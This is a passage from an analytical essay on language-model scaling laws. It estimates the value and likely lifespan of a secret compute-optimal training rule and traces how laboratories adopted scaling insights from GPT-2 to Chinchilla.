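The advantage grows because the rival keeps enlarging its model even though the model mainly needs more training text. At the largest budget, the refitted penalty is 0.018 for limited model size and 0.084 for limited data, so even a model of unlimited size would eliminate less than a fifth of the avoidable loss.

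A secret compute-optimal law would have saved little money at first. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million. The refitted formula would have saved about $5 million of that, and the printed one about $8 million. At the same price per operation, a run using 100 times as much compute would cost $1.2 billion, and either version of the formula would save roughly $1 billion of it.

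The figures for larger budgets are probably too high. They assume that rivals would have followed the rule well past the point where its authors expected it to fail, which was very roughly three times GPT-3's compute. A company about to train a model with 5 trillion parameters would have had good reason to check first that the rule still held.

Real models are a better test. By the same method, the multiplier for Gopher is 3.9 with the printed constants and 2.0 with the refitted ones. For Megatron-Turing NLG, which had even less text for its size, the figures are 6.3 and 2.9. PaLM used about eight times GPT-3's compute, but its figures are only about 3.6 and 1.7 because Google also trained it on more than twice as much text as GPT-3. By the refitted formula, the makers of the largest models were wasting roughly 40% to 65% of their compute, and nobody outside those companies could have known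 which of them would continue to do so.

### Cheaper models to run

Once a model is in use, processing each token takes about two operations per parameter. The 41-billion-parameter model would therefore need less than a quarter of GPT-3's compute per token for as long as people used it.

However, if we also count the compute used to run the model after training, an even smaller model trained on even more text can use less compute overall. The table compares three models with the same predicted loss under the refitted constants, assuming that each processes 10 trillion tokens for its users. Compute is in units of 10^23 operations.

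| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Compute for use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 | 35 | 38 |
| Compute-optimal, 41 billion | 780 billion | 19 | 1.9 | 8.2 | 10 |
| Cheapest overall, 17 billion | 2.8 trillion | 167 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 6.3 |

At this level of use, GPT-3 costs almost four times as much in total as the compute-optimal model, compared with 1.6 times for training alone. But the cheapest model overall trains on more than eight times as many tokens per parameter as DeepMind's rule recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that developers now deliberately overtrain small models in this way.

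The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would have become less useful as the number of users grew, because developers would have trained smaller models for longer to save on serving them. The loss formula behind the ratio would have stayed useful, since a developer needs some such formula to work out how far past the optimum to go. But a rival without the formula could still have stumbled on the error in the 2020 rule. Any company that trained a small model for a long time to save on serving it would have found that the model was much better than the rule implied.

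### What published estimates say

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the correction was equivalent to 1.75 times as much compute at GPT-2's scale and 4 times as much at PaLM's. They found the lowest loss under OpenAI's formula for each compute budget, then calculated how much compute would reach the same loss under DeepMind's formula. Taken literally, this compares losses on different text with different vocabularies, so part of the multiplier could come from the text. Their figure of 4 is still close to the roughly 3.6 that DeepMind's printed constants give for PaLM.

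In the same study, Ho and colleagues estimated from more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023 that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance every 8.4 months. At that rate, a multiplier of 1.6 would equal about 6 months of the whole field's progress in algorithms, a multiplier of 3.0 about 13 months, and their own upper figure of 4 about 17 months. These conversions are rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That uncertainty alone means the 6 months could be anywhere from 3 to 10.

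For comparison, they estimated that the Transformer was worth a factor of 7.2. A correction worth a factor of 1.6 to 3 is smaller, but still large for a change that required no new architecture, software or hardware.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold improvement over LSTMs at the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers scaled by the 2020 rule contributed a factor of 352, DeepMind's correction 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the total is best divided by their logarithms, and the correction's share is then about 16%.

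Their method avoids the problem of different texts by putting both ways of allocating compute into DeepMind's loss formula. But they used the printed constants, and the refitted ones give about 2.4 instead of 3.7. They also note that nobody knows which rule many developers were following, so the figure does not show how much progress the correction caused.

Extended to GPT-3's compute, their formula gives a multiplier of about 11, far above the 3.0 calculated earlier from the same constants. The difference comes from what each calculation assumes the rival would train:

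| Rival's model, for about GPT-3's compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Multiplier, printed constants | Multiplier, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as OpenAI built it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's 2020 rule, with normal batches | 335 billion | 155 billion | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues' version of the rule | 513 billion | 102 billion | 11 | 5.4 |

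Gundlach and colleagues seem to have treated all the compute as the "minimum compute" in OpenAI's formula, which assumes very small batches and so leaves less text for each model. GPT-3 is a better guide to how rivals behaved, because several of them copied its training length of 300 billion tokens. Anyone who had followed the 2020 paper exactly would have lost about twice as much.

With the printed constants, the formula gives a multiplier of about 1.0 at 10^19 operations, 1.2 at 10^20 and 1.8 at 10^21, so a university group would have gained almost nothing from knowing the rule. Gundlach and colleagues conclude more generally that improvements of this kind favour developers who already have a lot of compute.

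### How long the secret would have lasted

Any large laboratory could have afforded the experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which catalogues 36 technical advances behind two openly available models, estimates that DeepMind's scaling experiments took 1.05 × 10^23 operations, a third of GPT-3's training compute. That is about $4 million at Cottier's price for GPT-3. According to the refitted formula, one run at GPT-3's scale would have saved slightly more compute than the experiments used. Barnett warns that such estimates leave out failed and preliminary work, but also that researchers could often have managed with less compute.

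Rediscovering the rule also took a shrinking share of the compute needed to train a large model. Barnett estimates that Meta's scaling experiments for Llama 3 used 6.6 × 10^22 operations, fewer than DeepMind's experiments, while the final model took almost 600 times as many.

Checking the rule would have been far cheaper than discovering it. DeepMind compared the two rules directly by training two models with 10^21 operations each, which together used less than a hundredth of GPT-3's compute. A competitor could have repeated this for under $100,000, and a one-sentence tip from someone who knew the answer would have been reason enough to try.

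Without such a hint, the error was easy to miss. By the refitted formula, the two models in DeepMind's comparison differ in loss by less than 0.01, and the larger one wastes only about 10% of its compute. The two rules nearly agree at smaller scales, so researchers who tested their plans on small models, as most do, would have found little wrong with the 2020 rule.

Keeping the answer inside the company would have been harder. The Chinchilla paper lists 22 authors and another 13 people in its acknowledgements. Researchers who changed jobs had already carried Baidu's experience of scaling to OpenAI and Google. The rule is short enough that an employee leaving DeepMind could have remembered it without taking any files or code.

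DeepMind's papers could also have revealed the rule. If the company had published Chinchilla's size and token count along with its test scores, readers could have worked out the ratio. Hiding the token count would have helped keep the secret, because outsiders might then have credited the result to better text or to the improved optimiser. But researchers can disclose details by accident, as DeepMind's did when they left unrounded constants in comments in the paper's source file, where Besiroglu and colleagues found them.

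Rivals might also have corrected the rule by accident. For unrelated reasons, a laboratory could have made the changes that Porian and colleagues later tested, such as a shorter warmup and better optimiser settings. It might then have noticed that its new scaling study gave smaller optimal model sizes.

Parts of the answer were public before March 2022. Komatsuzaki had proposed a constant ratio of tokens to parameters in 2019, and a 2020 blog post had predicted that developers would soon need to spend more of their compute on data. Neither had shown that the existing rule was already wrong for the models companies were training.

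It is harder to tell whether another laboratory had privately found the error. The models that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta released around that time suggest that those companies had not acted on it. By the refitted formula, training PaLM took about 10^24 more operations than necessary, over three times GPT-3's entire training compute. Google would hardly have wasted that much compute if the people planning PaLM had known about the error. OpenAI's case is less clear because it never published GPT-4's size or token count. Ho and colleagues think OpenAI probably had a better understanding of scaling laws by the time it trained GPT-4, but that understanding could have come from DeepMind's paper or from OpenAI's own work.

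The best evidence of how long the law could have stayed secret is that OpenAI's mistaken rule stood for 26 months before anyone published a proper correction, at a time when several companies could afford the experiments. By 2022, more companies were training large models and each mistake cost more, so a second discovery would probably have come sooner. A year seems a reasonable guess, though a leak by one employee could have cut that to a few months.

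### Richer rivals and the supply of text

A multiplier matters less against a competitor with more money. If DeepMind's multiplier was 1.6, a rival could cancel it by spending 60% more on training. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), from Epoch AI, found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, ordinary growth in spending would cancel an advantage of 1.6 in about 7 months and one of 3.0 in about 15. The rival's model would still be larger and cost more to run.

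The secret law would also have been useless without more text. In DeepMind's formula, two models with the same loss and the same number of training tokens must be the same size, so a lab could save compute only by training on more tokens than its rival. Under the refitted formula, matching GPT-3's loss with the least compute takes 2.6 times as much text as GPT-3 used. But a smaller increase gives most of the savings. A model with 69 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens reaches GPT-3's loss with 1.5 times less compute, compared with 1.6 times less at the optimum.

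Larger compute budgets need far more text. Matching the hypothetical rival with 100 times GPT-3's compute would take 4.3 trillion tokens by the refitted formula and 6.1 trillion by the printed one, while the rival uses only 1 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues said their rule called for far more text than developers were using, and stressed the importance of collecting more. To train Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, DeepMind had already gone through its main collection of web pages 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times. It had used only about a fifth of its news articles and an eighth of its computer code, so it still had unused text, but less of the kind it relied on most.

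## When the insight was public and when laboratories acted on it

Before 2020, few laboratories intended to train a very large model, and a secret rule for allocating compute would have been worth little to the rest. Whether laboratories were slow to act depends on what one means by the scaling insight, which combines five claims: error falls predictably as data grows, error falls predictably as models grow, a formula can divide a compute budget between data and model size, a lower loss brings useful new abilities, and the gains justify a very large bet. The evidence for these claims came years apart, and so did the spending.

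### From GPT-2 to Turing-NLG

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The company called it a direct scale-up of its 2018 model, GPT, with over ten times the parameters and training text. It expected more compute and data to bring further gains but gave no figures.

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, tested four language models, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on several tasks without training them specifically for those tasks. The largest matched or beat three of four older systems at answering questions about a passage, without training on the 127,000 examples those systems had used. It could also translate some French into English, although OpenAI had tried to remove all non-English pages from its training data. Scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of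 model size.

Most of these abilities were still weak. GPT-2 correctly answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions, and its summaries of news articles scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article. Radford and colleagues judged its performance far from usable in practice.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", OpenAI's GPT-2 paper, cited Baidu's 2017 study and suggested that similar trends continued beyond a billion parameters. Amodei and Child co-wrote both this paper and OpenAI's scaling laws paper, so people on the scaling project knew of Baidu's curves at least eleven months before publishing their own.

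Three companies soon trained larger models. Compute in the table is 6 × N × D, except for T5, which used about half that because each token passes through only half of the network.

| Model | Developer | Public | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | Not published | Not published |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | 157 billion | 90 |
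| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | 1 trillion | 380 |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | 157 billion | 190 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3,640 |

Nvidia's main problem was memory. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) used a model with 1.2 billion parameters as their single-GPU baseline. To train one with 8.3 billion, they split the calculations in each layer among eight GPUs and ran 64 such groups at once. They wrote in the paper's March 2020 revision that larger language models were "dramatically more useful" for tasks such as answering questions. But enlarging BERT, Google's 2018 model, made it worse until they rearranged the connections inside its layers.

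In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues at Google asked how best to use four times as much compute. Their starting model, with 220 million parameters, scored 71.4 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests. Training it four times as long raised the score to 74.7. Doubling both its size and its training gave 77.2, and quadrupling its size alone gave 78.0. On GLUE, an older collection, doubling both did slightly better than quadrupling the size. The team saw no large difference between those two options and did not fit a formula.

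Microsoft announced Turing-NLG on 10 February 2020 (BigDATAwire, *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model*, 2020). OpenAI had posted its scaling laws 18 days earlier, too late for them to have shaped the model. Microsoft said in *Turing-NLG* that it was following a trend for larger models to give better results. It also made the business argument that training one large model and sharing it across many tasks is more efficient than training a new model for each.

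Baidu's 2017 scaling study had nine authors. By late 2019, three of them were helping other companies train some of the largest language models at the time. Narang and Zhou worked on T5, and Patwary worked on Megatron-LM.

### Five claims, five dates

| Claim | First public | Evidence at the time | First laboratory to spend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error falls predictably with data | 1993 for reading digits; December 2017 across four kinds of task | Learning curves, over a range of up to 1,000 times in Baidu's case | AT&T Bell Laboratories, on three weeks of training; later Baidu, on speech |
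| Error falls predictably with model size | February 2019 as a trend in large language models; September 2019 as a formula | Four sizes of GPT-2; forecasts for much smaller networks | OpenAI, with GPT-2 |
| A formula can allocate compute | June 2019 as a rough ratio; January 2020 as a full rule | Three small models; then OpenAI's runs with up to 1.5 billion parameters | OpenAI, with GPT-3 |
| Lower loss brings useful new abilities | February 2019 | GPT-2's weak but untrained-for skills | Nvidia, with Megatron-LM |
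| The gains justify a very large bet | March 2019 as a general argument; May 2020 with a demonstration | The history of AI; then GPT-3 | OpenAI, with GPT-3 |

Some of these entries are debatable. Baidu's 2015 speech study had already found that a larger network made fewer errors, and its 2017 study showed how the best model size grew with data, but neither gave a law for how error falls with model size. Nvidia also had another reason to train Megatron-LM, because it sells the GPUs such models need. GPT-3 followed OpenAI's allocation rule only loosely.

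Evidence for one claim is also weak evidence for the next. A smooth loss curve does not show which abilities a lower loss will bring, and a model can gain abilities that are worth less than they cost. In December 2017 the public had good evidence for the claim about data, partial evidence for the claim about model size, and almost none for the other three.

### How contested the bet was

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known general argument for relying on computation. He wrote that researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems, which helped for a while, but that general methods using more computation then overtook those systems. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thought the field still had not thoroughly learned the lesson. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019)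 replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*.

The essay contains no measurements and does not mention language models. Sutton chose his examples after methods that relied on computation had succeeded, and he did not look for cases where people had spent heavily on computation and gained little. His main premise, that computation keeps getting cheaper, is as much a reason to wait as to spend. By Cottier's estimates, Meta's final training run for its GPT-3 replica cost $1.7 million, two years after OpenAI had spent $12 million on the original.

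Google's T5 team cited Sutton's argument and Baidu's study as evidence that scaling up tends to beat more carefully engineered methods. So some of the people training large models already accepted this lesson, but they disagreed about how far to take it.

Gwern Branwen (2020) argued in *The scaling hypothesis*, an essay dated 28 May, that simple networks acquire more sophisticated behaviour as they grow, given enough data and compute. He thought most laboratories had the money and hardware to build GPT-3 but did not believe the hypothesis. In his view, Google Brain was too focused on products, and DeepMind believed it had to invent the components of intelligence one by one.

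Branwen kept adding to the essay, which makes it harder to use as evidence of what people thought in May. In one passage he observed that by 26 October 2020 nobody had released a dense model larger than Turing-NLG, apart from GPT-3. He took this as a sign that other laboratories still dismissed scaling. But DeepMind started training the 280-billion-parameter Gopher the following month, and Irving recalled that work on larger language models there had begun in late 2019. Branwen judged laboratories' views by what they had published, which made them look more sceptical than they were.

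His account of his own doubts is more reliable, because it does not flatter him. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he admits he expected scaling to become hard to justify at around 100 billion parameters. He had taken results from Megatron-LM, T5, Turing-NLG and other models as signs that the gains were already shrinking, despite OpenAI's scaling laws.

A reader could reasonably have concluded that returns from scale were diminishing from scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. GPT-2's four sizes scored 46%, 55%, 60% and 63%, so the gain per doubling in size fell from about 6 points to 4 and then 3. Turing-NLG was twice the size of Megatron-LM and scored only 1.5 points higher. GPT-3 then scored 76% without examples in its prompt, a gain of about 2.4 points per doubling since Turing-NLG, and 86% with examples. The earlier scores gave no reason to expect the added gain from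 examples.

The argument over scaling continued after GPT-3. Branwen recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that many readers found it absurd to train a model over 100 times the size of GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks. A later blog post, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, predicted that still larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. Reasoning models have since proved that forecast wrong, though they needed reinforcement learning as well as scale.

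Companies were interested in size, however. *Bigger is Better*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared language modelling to an arms race. The leading companies agreed that larger models were better, and most were willing to pay for one several times larger than the last, but OpenAI paid for one ten times larger.

### Was only conviction missing?

The insight was arguably public by December 2017, when Hestness and colleagues wrote that enlarging both the dataset and the model would probably bring predictable gains in accuracy in many real applications. The GPT-2 and T5 papers both cite their study, so people who could act on it had read it. The Transformer and most of the text that GPT-3 later trained on were also public.

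The behaviour of Nvidia and Microsoft supports this view. In February 2020 they had the largest dense language model, software for training bigger ones, and plenty of GPUs. They did not release a larger one together until October 2021, 17 months after GPT-3. Over that period, their technical ability changed less than their idea of what a very large model was for. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) cites as a motive the impressive improvements that others had obtained from larger models.

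Branwen also quotes Ilya Sutskever, who said that data and compute were not enough without the conviction that combining them would work. But Sutskever was talking about a lack of supervised data (labeled examples) and about people who doubted that anyone could train large neural networks at all. His remarks fit the early 2010s better than 2017, when large networks were standard.

The opposing argument is that even an executive who believed the 2017 paper entirely would have had a poor case for spending $12 million on a language model. The paper had no rule for dividing compute and no evidence of new abilities.

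The timing supports this side. Nobody released a much larger language model in the year after Baidu's paper, but Nvidia, Google and Microsoft all did so in the year after GPT-2. The largest published dense model grew elevenfold in that year. Laboratories responded much faster to a model that people could see working than to a set of curves. (Better software helped as well, so the demonstration does not deserve all the credit.)

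The stronger argument is that the 2017 paper was not a sufficient reason to spend. The conviction argument works better for the period between February 2019 and May 2020, when several companies had seen GPT-2's abilities and could afford a much larger model. Even then, OpenAI had its own scaling experiments as well as conviction. It did not publish those experiments until January 2020, and if Cottier's guess is right, it had finished training GPT-3 before publishing them.

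OpenAI also had less to lose by betting on scale. As Branwen pointed out, it could not have competed with DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it would have given up little if the bet had failed. Whether the gains justify a very large bet therefore depends partly on who is making it, and Google could have agreed with OpenAI about every curve and still reasonably have preferred to wait.

### Hardware, the Transformer and hindsight

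The richest laboratories did not lack total computing power. Branwen cites an OpenAI estimate that training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, about half of what GPT-3 used. But AlphaGo Zero used most of that compute to play games against itself, with a network that fit on one processor. A model of GPT-3's size has to be split across many processors that constantly exchange results.

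Software for dividing a model among GPUs was immature in 2017. Hestness and colleagues thought that dividing their largest models would require significant software changes. Tools for doing so appeared in 2018, but Shoeybi and colleagues at Nvidia objected that developers had to rewrite their models to use them. Their own method needed only a few additions to ordinary code, and Nvidia released it. Microsoft then built on Nvidia's code and added its own software, which cut the number of GPUs needed for Turing-NLG from 1,024 to 256. A laboratory that wanted to train a model with 100 billion parameters in early 2018 would have had to invent much of this software first.

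Branwen thinks the Transformer mattered less, and that recurrent networks would probably have worked with enough compute. That may be true, but using them would have made the project far more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a recurrent network would need about 350 times the compute to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 operations, or roughly 15 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The estimate extrapolates a long way from small models, but even a much smaller increase in compute would have put the project beyond OpenAI's budget. The project therefore depended on the Transformer, which had appeared six months before Baidu's paper.

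It is easy to overrate how clear all this was at the time, so it helps to count only forecasts that people wrote down in advance. OpenAI's January 2020 laws predicted loss, but not abilities. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear at the scale where they did. In December 2020 he added that almost no researcher would say what a model with a trillion parameters would be able to do. People could forecast a larger model's cost and, roughly, its loss, but not its abilities.

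Failures are also easy to forget. A team that enlarged BERT in 2019, saw it get worse and gave up would have had real evidence that scaling did not work. Nvidia found out why the larger model got worse, but a less persistent group might not have.

### Who could use each result, and how soon they did

| Case | What it gave readers | Who could use it | First use in a large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
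| Baidu, December 2017 | Curves for data and for the best model size | Anyone deciding how much data to collect | OpenAI cited it for GPT-2 after 14 months |
| Rosenfeld's group, September 2019 | A formula joining size and data, fitted to small networks | Anyone able to train a few dozen small models | DeepMind fitted a formula with the same core after 30 months |
| OpenAI, January 2020 | Laws for loss and a rule for spending compute | Laboratories with millions of dollars for one run | OpenAI itself, in GPT-3, within four months |
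| DeepMind, March 2022 | A corrected rule and a model that confirmed it | Anyone already training language models | Meta's largest LLaMA model came close to the ratio after 11 months |

The last column is only a rough measure of influence. A citation does not prove that OpenAI planned GPT-2 around Baidu's curves, and DeepMind could have arrived at its formula without the 2019 paper. OpenAI also had its own results before it published them. DeepMind was the first outside laboratory to train a dense model larger than GPT-3. It began training that model ten months after OpenAI's scaling paper, but had started scaling up before the paper came out.

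The amount of new spending a paper's findings required probably affected how quickly laboratories acted on them. To act on OpenAI's laws, a company had to spend far more on one model than it ever had before, on the basis of a forecast. By 2022 the large laboratories had already accepted that expense. They could apply DeepMind's findings by spending the same money on a smaller model trained on more data, which would perform better and be cheaper to run.
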